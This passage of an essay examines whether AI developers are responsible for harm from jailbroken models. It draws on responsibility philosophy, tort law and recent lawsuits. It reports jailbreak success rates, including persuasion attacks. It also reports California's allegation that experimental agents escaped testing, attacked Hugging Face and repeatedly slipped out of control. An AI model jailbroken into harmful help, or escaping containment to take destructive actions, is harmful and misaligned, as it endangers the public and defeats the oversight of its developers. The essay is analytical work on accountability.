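A new release can be less safe than the last, as Franco found with Fable 5.1. When the adaptive search was combined with a single message that uses persuasion, the success rate was 8.19% against Fable 5.1, compared with 2.72% against Fable 5 and 5.76% against Opus 4.8. Persuasion accounted for most of the increase from Fable 5. It worked on 0.42% of requests to Fable 5 and 7.63% of requests to Fable 5.1.

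Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, which may have inflated the attack success rate for that model. Fable 5 also replied to only 56.1% of the attacks, compared with 76.4% for Fable 5.1, so it had fewer chances to give a harmful answer. Among attacks that drew a reply, the adaptive search succeeded at similar rates, 9.7% for Fable 5 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1, but the gap for persuasion remained large, at 0.7% for Fable 5 and 9.5% for Fable 5.1. The new weakness to persuasion therefore looks real, though its exact size is uncertain.

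Robustness improved in some areas and worsened in others, which a single score would hide. The search produced harmful answers to 10.2% of child safety requests on Fable 5 and 5.5% on Fable 5.1. Both models failed on about 1% or less of cybersecurity requests, compared with 9.24% for Opus 4.8. But on Fable 5.1, the two attacks succeeded on 13.52% of requests about crime and fraud and 45.6% of those about psychological manipulation.

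These figures are compatible with FAR.AI's finding no universal jailbreak for Opus 4.8 or Fable 5, because the two measured different things. FAR.AI looked for one fixed attack that would work on three quarters of the requests in a field, while Franco counted every request for which some attack obtained a harmful answer. Real rates would also be lower than Franco's, because Franco did not reproduce all the filters and monitoring that surround a commercial product.

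Weak models can also improve quickly. F5 Labs (2026), a security company's research group, publishes a monthly index of how well models resist attack. In July 2026, the newest leading models scored from 16.25 (Grok 4.3) to 93.08 (Claude Sonnet 5). F5 Labs' *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* (2026) reports that in August Fable 5 entered at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom, which agrees with FAR.AI's ranking. A later edition of F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* ranks Grok 4.7 third with 93.31, slightly ahead of Claude Opus 5, and Fable 5.1 seventh. If the index is a fair guide, Grok went from one of the weakest models to one of the strongest within months. This fits FAR.AI's view that other companies were already using known remedies for the weaknesses it found in Grok and Gemini.

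### The protection that developers have achieved

Anthropic and OpenAI have made the most progress against jailbreaks in the fields where they fear mass harm. By July 2026 their leading models resisted ready-made jailbreaks for requests about weapons and cyberattacks. People in a paid contest needed tens of hours to find one serious failure in Anthropic's classifiers. No company has shown that its safeguards hold against experts with automated tools, and Davies thinks the field is far from stopping determined attackers, because they improve whenever the defences do.

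Across companies, safeguards are strongest in biology, partly because some dangerous biology requests have few innocent uses. The UK AI Security Institute notes that developers can block such requests without hindering many legitimate users. Requests about fraud, manipulation or self-harm are harder to separate from ordinary conversation, and developers have put less work into safeguards against them, so a teenager in distress may have weaker protection than someone asking about a pathogen. On Fable 5.1, Franco's two attacks succeeded on 8.10% of requests in the category that includes self-harm.

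The institute still sees value in safeguards that experts can break. The cost of building a model with a given ability falls quickly, and others will eventually offer models with the same ability and weaker protection, or release them for anyone to download and alter. Strong safeguards on the leading models delay when a dangerous ability becomes cheap and easy to misuse. This gives governments and companies time to prepare, for example by fixing the software flaws that a later model would help attackers find.

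## Whether developers lack control over a model that can be jailbroken

Developers can make their safeguards hard to break, but none has shown that its safeguards always hold. This supports an argument for excusing developers, which extends Matthias's reasoning about the learning elevator to models that people attack on purpose.

1. People are responsible for a harm only if they had control over whether it happened.
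2. To control whether something happens is to be able to exclude it.
3. No developer can exclude jailbreaks.
4. So no developer controls whether its model gives harmful help, and none is responsible for what people do with that help.

The argument rests on a general principle, which *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* illustrates with a driver whose wheel comes off on the road. If she drives responsibly, has the car checked regularly and could not have foreseen the fault, she is blameless for the damage. A careful developer seems to have an even better excuse. It trained the model to refuse, attacked it to find weaknesses and put filters around it, and then a stranger worked hard to get past these safeguards, as if someone had loosened the driver's wheel.

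### Whether control requires a guarantee

A developer can rule out jailbreaks by never releasing a model, or by limiting it to answers that staff have approved. The test results support the claim that no developer can rule them out for a general assistant open to the public. But a company that offers one has chosen to take on the risk, even if it cannot remove it afterwards.

The claim that control means being able to exclude an outcome is harder to defend. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, compare a drunk driver with a sober one who has an accident because the sun is in her eyes. Neither could exclude an accident, but only the drunk driver exposed other people to an unacceptable risk, and only he is to blame. Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, point out that people also have limited knowledge and control of their own behaviour. If such limits removed responsibility,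 people would not be responsible for much of what they ordinarily do. Vallor and Vierkant accept, however, that AI can make the limits worse.

Even the example of the wheel can be explained without the strong definition. A driver who never had her car checked would be just as unable to stop the wheel once it came loose, and most people would blame her. The careful driver is excused because she took precautions and could not have foreseen the fault.

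In 1998 the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza published an influential account of control that does not require a guarantee. It draws on a kind of example from Harry Frankfurt, in which a neuroscientist is ready to interfere with a man's brain if he shows any sign that he won't do a certain act. The man does it for his own reasons, so the neuroscientist never interferes. He could not have avoided the act, but he still seems responsible for it. Fischer and Ravizza conclude that responsibility depends on how people come to act, and they call the control it requires guidance control. As Veluwenkamp and Hindriks summarise it, guidance control requires that an agent be able to recognise moral reasons and act on them.

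For Fischer and Ravizza, a person can have guidance control over an act if they would have acted differently for some strong reason. They do not require people to act on every good reason, because then anyone who ignored one would have an excuse. A company that releases a model despite worrying test results can therefore have guidance control over the release, if some strong reason could have made it hold back. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from all its customers after a government order, so strong reasons evidently can change what it does.

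This shows that control does not require a guarantee, but it does not show that developers control every harm that follows a release. For a person to control the consequences of an act, Fischer and Ravizza also require that the outcome depend in the right way on what the person did. An attack on a hospital with a jailbroken model depends on both the release of the model and the free choice of the person who broke its safeguards.

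### What a developer still controls

A developer has the least control over individual answers, because it cannot test every input. But it has not lost control in quite the same way as Matthias's elevator maker. Danaher explains in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that makers are ordinarily responsible for a machine because they set its operating parameters. A jailbreak does not change those parameters.

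A developer has far more control over how often and how easily its safeguards fail. Anthropic's classifiers stopped most of the attacks that had worked without them, and Grok became harder to jailbreak in biology from one version to the next. The control is imperfect, since Fable 5.1 was weaker against persuasion than Fable 5, which Anthropic presumably did not intend.

A developer that runs a model on its own computers has its strongest control over who can use it. It can choose its customers, watch for misuse, close accounts, add a filter overnight or withdraw the model. When an outsider plants instructions in an email, the deployer has similar control because it decides whether the assistant may send files without approval.

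| What is controlled | Model on the developer's own computers | Model that anyone can download |
|---|---|---|
| A single answer | Partial control, with no guarantee | Partial control at first, none once someone alters the copy |
| How often and how cheaply safeguards fail | Substantial control, before and after release | Control only before release |
| Whether people can use the model, and under what supervision | Nearly full control | Control only over the decision to release |

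After releasing an open-weight model, a developer can publish a safer version, but it cannot see how people use the copies they have already downloaded, and it cannot repair or recall those copies. The argument that developers lack control is therefore strongest for what happens after such a release. But the decision to release is also more serious, because the developer cannot reverse it.

A defender of developers could reply that a developer can control how often its safeguards fail without controlling whether a particular harm occurs. Suppose better safeguards would have cut the success rate of each attempt from 5% to 1%. They would probably have stopped an attacker who succeeded on a single attempt, since they would block four in five of the attempts that now succeed. But if the attacker made 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would have fallen only from about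 99% to about 63%, so the better safeguards would have stopped only about 36% of the attackers who succeeded. A developer's control over a given harm therefore depends partly on how persistent the attacker was.

One response is to judge developers by the risk they create rather than by particular harms. *Mele's Digital Zygote* examines a pragmatic view on which responsibility depends only on forward-looking estimates of risk. On that view there is no decisive gap between humans and neural networks, because both create risks that others can measure and manage. However, machines might then be treated more leniently than people when something has already gone wrong. A victim wants to know who is responsible for the injury, and being told that the average risk was low doesn't answer that question.

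### Gaps in responsibility and gaps in control

Sometimes there seems to be a responsibility gap only because nobody can find the culprit. Lauwaert and Oimann, in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, give the example of stepping in chewing gum. Whoever dropped it is to blame but is long gone. Likewise, a stranger who hides instructions in an email is to blame even if never traced. A responsibility gap in Matthias's sense exists only if nobody is responsible, however much investigators find out.

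Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias described only one of several problems. In a culpability gap, nobody deserves blame because AI made the outcome too hard to predict or control. In a moral accountability gap, the people involved can no longer explain to others why things happened as they did. In a public accountability gap, citizens cannot get such an explanation from public bodies. An active responsibility gap arises when people who build or use AI are unaware of their duty to prevent harm, or are unable or unwilling to fulfil it. A developer with excellent safeguards might deserve no blame for a jailbreak but still owe its victims an explanation. Engineers who regard misuse as entirely the user's problem create an active responsibility gap before anyone is hurt.

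Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also doubt that unpredictability excuses those who knowingly accept it. In their view, a military commander who consciously deploys an unpredictable system can be culpable if it unlawfully kills civilians, and so can a car company manager who puts a vehicle on the road knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour. They consider it more controversial to blame the people who build the technology, who have less power over such decisions. By this reasoning, the executives who approve a model's release would be easier to hold culpable for harm from jailbreaks than the engineers who trained it.

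Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller take a more relaxed view, arguing that society accepts occasional bridge collapses for which no one is to blame, if the builders kept the risk as low as was technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable, but object that this standard leaves engineers to decide what is reasonable. Jailbreaks support the objection. Anthropic's early prototype filter was technically feasible but refused too many ordinary requests to be sold, so someone has to decide how many harmless requests a safer model may refuse, which is not a technical question.

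Their own remedy is "meaningful human control", which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, developed from Fischer and Ravizza's account. It requires the whole system of people and machines to respond to the reasons of the relevant people. It also requires at least one person in the chain to understand the system's limits and know that others may fairly hold that person responsible for what it does. The second requirement is easy to apply to a company that publishes its test results. The first is harder to apply, because a jailbroken model responds to the attacker's reasons. A strict reading implies that no public model is under meaningful human control, while a looser one needs a limit on tolerable failures, which the requirement does not include.

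Veluwenkamp and Hindriks deny that responsibility gaps exist, a position they had already defended in *The risks of autonomous machines* (2023). A gap would be a case in which blame is fitting but nobody can be blamed. They argue that this is contradictory, because if blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and nobody can have a reason to do the impossible. In real cases, they argue, either the harm was an accident and blame is not fitting, or "enablers" such as designers, manufacturers and regulators are indirectly to blame.

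They think the real problem is a control gap, which exists when a system has less control than it should and so exposes others to unacceptable risk. This definition explains why a developer need not guarantee that its model can't be jailbroken. A model that is easy to jailbreak may have a control gap while one that is very hard to jailbreak does not, although neither developer can rule out a jailbreak. A control gap can exist before it has hurt anyone, and the enablers are already to blame for leaving it open.

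Critics objected that this account would make a machine acceptable as soon as it made fewer mistakes than humans. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks replied that the standard for machines may be higher. They do not say how to set that standard, and the dispute over jailbreaks is largely about where to set it. Their argument against responsibility gaps also depends on a definition of "fitting" that already implies a reason to blame. Someone who uses "gap" to mean only that a harm calls for an answer nobody owes can do so without contradiction. Veluwenkamp has since proposed, in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025), replacing the concept with two more precise ones, epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments.

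### Answering for harm without being at fault

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that AI creates too many responsible people rather than too few. He starts from Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver deserves no blame, but it would be callous of him to shrug and call it bad luck. He owes the parents an answer that explains what happened and what care he took, and acknowledges his part in it.

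Kiener calls this strict moral answerability. People are strictly answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against harms of that kind, even if they fulfilled that duty. He adapts the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason we fail to satisfy becomes a reason to do the next best thing. For the driver, the next best thing includes answering to the family. Kiener offers this as the best explanation of such cases, not as a proof.

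In one of Kiener's AI examples, Carol writes software that speeds up a car when it detects a brief gap in the fog, and Dan fits tyres that grip poorly in the wet. Neither choice alone would have caused a crash, but together they do. Both must answer for the whole crash, because adding a second responsible person does not reduce the first person's share. In a jailbreak, the developer contributes the model and the user contributes the attack, so on Kiener's view both must answer for the harm, though the user may be the only one at fault. Kiener also holds that people need not answer for a harm their act would have caused if something else had not caused it first. A developer therefore cannot avoid responsibility by saying that the attacker would otherwise have used a rival's model, and the rival owes the victim nothing.

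David Shoemaker, another philosopher of responsibility, holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, so the lorry driver would not be answerable. This objection is weaker against Kiener's case about developers, since releasing a model does reflect a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. Others may say that answerability is too weak and leaves a gap in blame. Kiener replies that a fair practice of answering might make further blame unnecessary, and that blame remains appropriate where an inquiry uncovers fault. That is optimistic, because a hospital that has lost its records wants compensation as well as an explanation, and strict answerability does not promise compensation. Unlike strict liability in law, it lets people avoid blame and payment by showing that they took due care.

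Kiener also acknowledges that there may be too many answerable people to pursue, and that picking out a few would be arbitrary. He suggests that one party could volunteer to answer for the harm, which would let others hold it answerable without injustice. A company facing a lawsuit, however, has little reason to volunteer.

### Who created the uncontrolled situation

In *Closing the Responsibility Gap*, Gong (2025) argues that when nobody seems responsible, responsibility should go mainly to people who meet two conditions. They intentionally and voluntarily exercised "prerequisite control", meaning control over the earlier step that caused the situation to become uncontrolled, and they expected to benefit personally. Gong argues that every apparent responsibility gap involves at least one such person.

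A commercial developer easily meets both conditions, since it freely chose to release the model and expected to earn money from it. Losing control later does not excuse it, because its responsibility rests on the choice to release. The proposal's weakness is that other people also meet the conditions, including the user who breaks the safeguards to commit fraud and, arguably, the office worker who connects an assistant to an inbox to save time. Few people would hold the worker as responsible as the developer, so the proposal needs a way to weigh how much each person controlled and stood to gain.

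The condition about benefit also raises doubts. A charity that gives away a downloadable model for no reward may create more danger than a company that sells access to a guarded one. The condition excludes almost nobody if prestige counts as a benefit, but otherwise it lets the charity escape responsibility. Expecting to profit doesn't give anyone more control over the outcome, and is better understood as a reason why it is fair to make someone bear a cost. *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* notes that legal liability often does not openly follow this principle, although some forms of strict liability, including product liability, arguably rest on it in part.

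### California's ban on blaming the machine

California has barred one version of the argument by statute. Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant sued over harm allegedly caused by AI they "developed, modified, or used" may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule covers users too, so a person who jailbreaks a model and harms someone with it cannot use that defense either.

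The ban was largely preventive. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), no defendant had yet won with this defence. The committee cited a Canadian case in which Air Canada tried it, arguing that its website's chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. A tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay him $812.02.

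TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that courts would read the bill as excluding any evidence about how an AI system behaved. The final text, clarified by Senate amendments in September 2025, lets defendants present any other affirmative defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and evidence about the comparative fault of others. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, defendants can still invoke the First Amendment's protection of speech, or Section 230, a federal law that shields online services from liability for what their users post. They can also argue that the plaintiff has not proved every element of negligence or strict liability.

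The statute therefore blocks the defence that Matthias's elevator company might have raised, that the machine changed its own behaviour and nobody else caused the delay. It has little effect on the usual defence in a jailbreak case, which is to blame the user. In its answer to the Raine family, OpenAI said that Adam had repeatedly bypassed the safety mechanisms, not that ChatGPT had acted on its own. A developer in California can still argue that the user was mostly at fault, that the user's act was the real cause, or that it could not have foreseen the harm.

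## Whether known vulnerability makes the harm foreseeable

The last of those defences, that the developer could not have foreseen the harm, is harder to sustain for a company that has said its safeguards will probably fail. Whether the defence succeeds depends on how precisely someone must foresee an outcome to be responsible for it.

### Tracing the harm back to the release

Fischer and Tognazzini (2009), in *The Truth about Tracing*, describe a man, Dan, who gets drunk at a party, drives home and runs over a pedestrian because drink has slowed his reflexes. Dan could not avoid the accident when it happened, but he is still responsible because he had earlier controlled whether he got drunk, and everyone knows, or should know, that alcohol impairs driving. Philosophers use the term tracing for basing responsibility for an uncontrolled outcome on an earlier choice that the person did control.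 Tracing works only if the person could also reasonably be expected, at that earlier time, to know the likely results.

Tracing offers a reply to a developer who says that it had no control over what a stranger did with its model.

1. When the stranger broke the safeguards, the developer may have been unable to prevent the harm.
2. Earlier, the developer freely chose to release the model.
3. At that time it knew, or should have known, that people would break the safeguards and that some of them would do harm.
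4. So the developer can be responsible for the harm, even if it could do nothing about it on the day.

Matthias allowed for this argument in his note about selling learning elevators without proper warning. But a warning does less good with jailbreaks. The owner of an office tower can read it and decide whether to take the risk, but the patients of a hospital attacked with a jailbroken model never agreed to it.

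The comparison with Dan understates the responsibility of some developers. Dan cannot sober up on the way home, but a developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it at any time, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Each day it keeps the model on sale, it makes a further choice, usually knowing more than it did at launch. If it learns of a working jailbreak in March and leaves it open until a criminal uses it in June, there is no need to trace the harm back to the release. Only developers of open-weight models make their last such choice at release.

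### Vargas's objection

Vargas (2005), in *The Trouble with Tracing*, pointed out that people often make the earlier choice at a time when nobody could have foreseen the later outcome. His best-known example is Jeff, who decides at 15 to become a jerk because he thinks it will make him popular with girls. The plan works, and he remains a jerk as an adult. As a middle-aged manager, he has to lay off some employees and does it rudely, with no regard for their feelings. Most people would hold him responsible. If he can no longer help acting this way, his responsibility has to come from the choice he made at 15, but no 15-year-old could foresee that he would one day lay people off. Vargas concludes that philosophers must give up tracing, refine the knowledge condition, or accept that people are responsible less often than we suppose.

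A developer could likewise argue that, on the day of release, nobody could have foreseen that a particular stranger would invent a new attack eight months later and use it against a particular hospital.

Fischer and Tognazzini reply that whether an outcome is foreseeable depends on how one describes it. Jeff could not have foreseen that he would fire those employees on that day in that way, or that he would fire anyone. But he could have foreseen that becoming a jerk would lead him to treat some people badly, and they argue that this is enough to make him responsible. In the same way, people who choose to get drunk are responsible for what they then do, although they could not have known what it would be.

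Vargas anticipated this reply and suggested changing the story so that Jeff thinks his new character is "cool" and does not see its bad side. Fischer and Tognazzini answer that Jeff should still have expected that his new character might make him treat others badly. A developer that sincerely thinks its model is helpful is in a similar position.

In another of Vargas's cases, Ruben comes home from a football match after a few beers, throws his four-year-old niece in the air as he always does, and drops her, breaking her leg. He could not have foreseen that he would drop her this time, but Fischer and Tognazzini think it is enough that he could have foreseen that he might drop her.

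Jeff's case is hard partly because decades and an unplanned career separate the choice from the harm. Releasing a model is closer to Dan's case, because the danger is common knowledge in the industry and the harm can follow within days.

Miller, in *Reasonable Foreseeability and Blameless Ignorance*, argues that the foreseeability test conflicts with the common view that blameless ignorance excuses, because someone may blamelessly fail to foresee a foreseeable outcome. Miller thinks that defenders of tracing should require actual foresight. That requirement would make little difference to the largest developers, which have put their expectations in writing. But it could excuse a small company that adapts a free model for schoolchildren and never thinks about misuse, unless the company is to blame for that.

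In *Transferred Culpability and the Problem of Voluntary Intoxication*, Tiffany rejects tracing altogether, arguing that a guilty state of mind must exist at the same time as the wrongful act. Tiffany would treat cases of extreme intoxication as cases of causing harm, without transferring guilt from the earlier choice to the later act. Applied to AI, this view would make two developers equally culpable if they released equally breakable models, even if a criminal used only one of the models. The developer whose model was used would also have contributed to a harm, which may give it obligations to the victims but would not make its choice any worse.

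### How precise the foresight must be

A developer can predict a harm much less confidently when the harm is described more precisely. Suppose that 100,000 people a year try to misuse a model, and that each has a one in 20,000 chance of seriously injuring someone with its help. The developer should expect about five such injuries a year, and the chance of at least one is over 99%. But the chance that any given user will cause one is 0.005%, so the developer would almost always be wrong to predict that a particular user will injure someone.

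| Description of the outcome | What the developer can know at release | Where this description matters |
|---|---|---|
| Someone will jailbreak the model | Near certain | Shows that safeguards will fail, but not that anyone will get hurt |
| Someone will use the jailbroken model to attack others | Likely for fraud or hacking, less so for rarer crimes | Fischer and Tognazzini's moral test and most of negligence law |
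| This user will harm this victim | Usually unknown | A duty to warn the victim or the police |

A developer that foresees a jailbreak can foresee harm from it only if the answers would really help people who want to do damage. Most jailbreaks hurt nobody, like the one that got Fable 5 to fix code.

Fischer and Tognazzini treat foresight as only one condition of responsibility. To be blameworthy, a seller must also have done something wrong in taking the risk. This answers an objection a critic could raise to the middle description, that it would make carmakers and knife shops blameworthy just for selling their products. Every carmaker knows that someone will die in one of its cars, and every shop that sells kitchen knives can expect that one of them will eventually wound somebody. Foreseeability can defeat the excuse that the harm came as a surprise, but it cannot settle whether taking the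 risk was wrong.

The reason the earlier choice was wrong also helps determine which description of the outcome had to be foreseeable. Becoming a jerk is bad because jerks treat people badly, so Jeff needed to foresee that he would treat people badly. Releasing a model with weak safeguards is bad because it will help people who want to do harm, so the developer needed to foresee that kind of help. If a user jailbreaks a model to get a forbidden joke and crashes the car while laughing at it, the developer is not responsible for the crash, because refusals are not meant to guard against bad driving.

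Owen (2009) cites Baron Pollock, a judge who held in 1850 that defendants should not be liable for consequences that no reasonable person would expect. Zipursky (2009) finds that foreseeability in modern negligence law bears on duty (whether the defendant owed the victim any care), breach (whether the defendant was careless), and proximate cause (whether the carelessness is closely enough connected to the injury).

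Two British decisions show how much a defendant must foresee. In *The Wagon Mound* (1961), a ship's crew spilled oil into Sydney Harbour, and days later the oil caught fire and burned a wharf. The Privy Council held that the ship's operators did not have to pay for the fire damage, because a reasonable person would have expected the oil to foul the wharf but not to burn. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers left paraffin lamps by an open manhole, and a boy was burned when a lamp fell in and caused an explosion. The boy won because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving the lamps there, even though the explosion was not. So the kind of harm must be foreseeable, but the way it comes about need not be. A jailbreak technique that nobody had thought of is more like the explosion in *Hughes* than the fire in *The Wagon Mound*, provided that the harm is of a kind the safeguards were meant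 to prevent.

In *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992), a case about a trenching machine that hit an underground cable, Florida's Supreme Court distinguished foreseeability in duty from foreseeability in causation. To decide whether a defendant owed a duty, Florida courts look at whether its conduct created a general zone of risk. To decide causation, they look more closely at the facts, but the defendant need not have foreseen exactly how the injury happened.

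### When someone else commits the crime

Dan ran over the pedestrian himself, but in a jailbreak the harm comes about through another person's decision. Many lawyers and philosophers long thought that such a decision meant the earlier party had not caused the harm. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave this idea its classic form in *Causation in the Law* (1959). In one of their examples, a man throws a lighted cigarette into dry bracken. As the flames are about to die out, a second man, acting independently, pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. Hart and Honoré hold that the second man caused the fire and the first did not, because a free, deliberate and informed act that aims at the harm breaks the causal chain.

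A criminal who jailbreaks a model to attack a hospital fits the description well. A teenager in a suicidal crisis may not, because it is doubtful how freely the teenager acts. An office worker whose assistant obeys a hidden instruction does not fit it, because the worker does not know what is happening, though the stranger who planted the instruction does.

Hart and Honoré recognised that the first person can still be responsible for giving someone else the opportunity to do harm, if they had a duty not to. In an English case, *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a house went out to buy wallpaper and left the front door unlocked. A thief walked in and stole jewellery. Although the thief acted freely and deliberately, the decorator had to pay, because the purpose of locking the door was to keep thieves out.

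The American Law Institute, whose Restatements summarise US law for judges, made this into a general rule. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), if a defendant is negligent partly because someone was likely to act in a certain way, that act does not excuse the defendant, even if it is a crime. The *Restatement (Third)* expresses the same idea by limiting liability to harms that result from the risks that made the defendant's conduct wrongful, even when another person's act intervenes.

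Goldberg and Zipursky (2009) criticise how the newer Restatement presents this. It is worded as a limit on liability, but they read its main purpose as allowing more liability, by replacing an older rule that looked for one final cause. They discuss a train engineer who fails to sound the horn at a crossing as an inattentive driver approaches. Under a final-cause rule, the driver's carelessness might excuse the engineer, even though the horn is there largely to warn such drivers.

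The rule fits jailbreaks closely. Developers build safeguards to stop people who want harmful help, so a developer cannot easily argue that such a person was unforeseeable. The same goes for a deployer that lets an assistant send files without approval after Microsoft has advised companies to assume that any model could be jailbroken. But the rule applies only to a defendant who was already negligent. A decorator who locks the door is not liable when a burglar picks the lock, and the rule does not settle how strong a developer's safeguards must be.

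### The Florida State University suits

The dispute over levels of description has reached a federal court in Florida. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded four others at Florida State University in Tallahassee, according to authorities cited by Claims Journal (2026). A year later Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation into ChatGPT's role, after prosecutors had read the accused man's conversations with it. In May 2026 Vandana Joshi, the widow of one of the dead, sued OpenAI. She claims the company "knew this would happen", which OpenAI denies (Martin, 2026). A survivor, Reese Gourley, also sued OpenAI in August (Cross, 2026).

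Joshi's negligence claim concerns how ChatGPT behaves in ordinary use. She alleges that it reinforced the gunman's delusions, gave him hazardous guidance, and failed to detect where the conversations were heading or refer them to a human. If he had used a jailbreak, OpenAI could also have argued that he deliberately bypassed its safeguards, but the dispute over foreseeability would be much the same.

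OpenAI asked the court in September 2026 to dismiss the case. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, it argued that it had no way of knowing the gunman's plans and no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped him. On a claim for failure to warn, OpenAI is right to focus on what it could have known about this particular user, because nobody can warn the police about a plan they do not know of.

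The argument is much weaker against the claim that OpenAI designed and released ChatGPT carelessly. That claim depends partly on whether OpenAI could foresee that some users would seek help with violence, and its own policy suggests that it did. OpenAI says that it trains its models to refuse requests that could "meaningfully enable violence" and that it notifies the police when conversations suggest an imminent threat.

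That does not mean Joshi should win. American courts seldom require people to protect others from a third person's crime unless they have a special relationship with the criminal or the victim. She would also have to prove that OpenAI was careless and that the shooting would have gone differently without ChatGPT.

Whether OpenAI could have known about this user is also open to dispute, because the conversations took place on its own computers. Unlike a gunmaker, a chatbot company may have months of records of what a customer was thinking. How much OpenAI should have noticed depends on what the user wrote and how closely a company ought to watch. A jailbreak would help OpenAI on this point, since a user who disguises a request also disguises the plan behind it. It would not help against the design claim, because OpenAI knew in general that users disguise their requests.

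The press had reported no ruling on the motion by early December 2026. The latest reported step was Joshi's reply to OpenAI's free-speech defence (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). The nearest precedent from a Florida federal court is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), which concerned a 14-year-old user's suicide (summarised in George Mason University's teaching material on chatbot liability, 2026). The judge let most of the claims go ahead, but no third person had committed a crime, so the case gives little guidance on intervening acts.

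Several states have also sued. The Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI's careless release of ChatGPT aided mass shooters "despite knowing the danger". In September a federal judge sent that case back to a state court, but Dickerson (2026), in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, explains that the ruling was about which court should hear it. Eight more states sued in October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that some of the complaints call the guardrails easy to circumvent and cite warnings from insiders. These suits mainly accuse OpenAI of misleading the public about safety, so the states do not need to show that OpenAI foresaw a particular kind of injury if they can show that it called a product safe while knowing that it was not.

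### California's complaint

California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over an attack that involved no jailbreak and no criminal user. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the public internet in July and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hundreds of agents took part, and the attack lasted about two and a half days. The state alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards while it trains and tests its models, and that the company learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

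The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and also describes the models as unpredictable. Both can be true. OpenAI might have known that such agents sometimes take destructive actions and that the test environment might not contain them, even if it couldn't predict which target they would choose or how they would break in. Matthias concludes from the unpredictability of the particular act that nobody is responsible, but under California's reasoning that conclusion doesn't follow.

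Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue in *Operational Agency* that the autonomy of AI systems obscures the foreseeability and intent on which legal doctrines depend. In their main example, a user asks an AI for a report on market trends, and the AI launches further agents that copy protected material on a large scale. That user may not have foreseen the copying. If the allegations in California are true, OpenAI's position is different, because it knew what the models could do and chose to test them without the usual protections.

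California alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but only the incidents before the July attack can show what OpenAI should have expected. The state also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs of trouble in the weeks before the attack. The difference between ignoring and missing them would be crucial on Miller's view of tracing, since a company that missed the signs did not actually foresee anything. It matters much less under a test of reasonable foreseeability. The claims rest on state laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, so even a win for California might not settle what counts as foreseeable in a negligence case.

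### Test results as proof of foresight

Developers publish reports on how their models did in adversarial testing, and plaintiffs have begun to quote such material. Joshi cites the safety report for OpenAI's o3 model, and a blog post in which OpenAI admitted releasing an update to its GPT-4o model after some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt "slightly off". She uses the testers' remark to support a claim of gross negligence, which is worse than ordinary carelessness. But OpenAI released that update on 25 April 2025, eight days after the shooting. The episode may help show how the company treats warnings, but it cannot show what the company knew about the version the gunman used.

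A test result is stronger evidence that harm was foreseeable when it is specific. A general statement that no model is perfectly secure adds little, since everyone in the industry knows it. A report that a named model will help with cyberattacks after a search costing a few hundred dollars is much stronger evidence, especially if the developer then leaves the weakness unfixed. The results can also come from outside the company. After FAR.AI published its figures for Grok and Gemini, neither model's developer could claim to be unaware of the weaknesses.

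Under a standard of reasonable foreseeability, a developer cannot usually avoid responsibility by not testing, because it is still answerable for what a reasonable company would have found. John's ignorance likewise did not excuse him after he threw away the instruction booklet unread. A requirement of actual foresight would reward ignorance more, though courts could still blame a company for choosing not to look.

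The worry still has some force. A developer that finds a serious weakness and releases the model anyway looks worse than one that never found it, and in many American states knowingly running a serious risk can lead to punitive damages on top of compensation. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 partly protects developers by barring plaintiffs from using repairs made after an injury to prove negligence. It does not cover tests done before the injury, and most federal courts do not extend it to investigations done afterward.

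Keeping test results secret would not help a developer much, because plaintiffs can usually obtain a company's internal records during a lawsuit. A team that expects a jury to read its report may instead test only where it hopes to do well, or describe bad results vaguely. Courts could reduce that temptation by treating a failure to test as seriously as a failure to act on the results.

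## How much the attacker's effort says about the developer's fault

A developer that could foresee misuse is negligent only if it also took too little care. The effort it took to break its safeguards seems like a good measure of that care. The developer seems careless if someone can break them with a sentence copied from a website, and careful if breaking them takes months of expert work.

FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A public jailbreak for the company's previous model worked on the new one unchanged, and attackers with little skill succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every field. By contrast, paid testers spent about 1,700 hours in total attacking Anthropic's latest classifiers and found one serious failure. Negligence law does not measure a developer's care by the attacker's effort, and the two do not always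 match, though few people would call DeepSeek and Anthropic equally careful.

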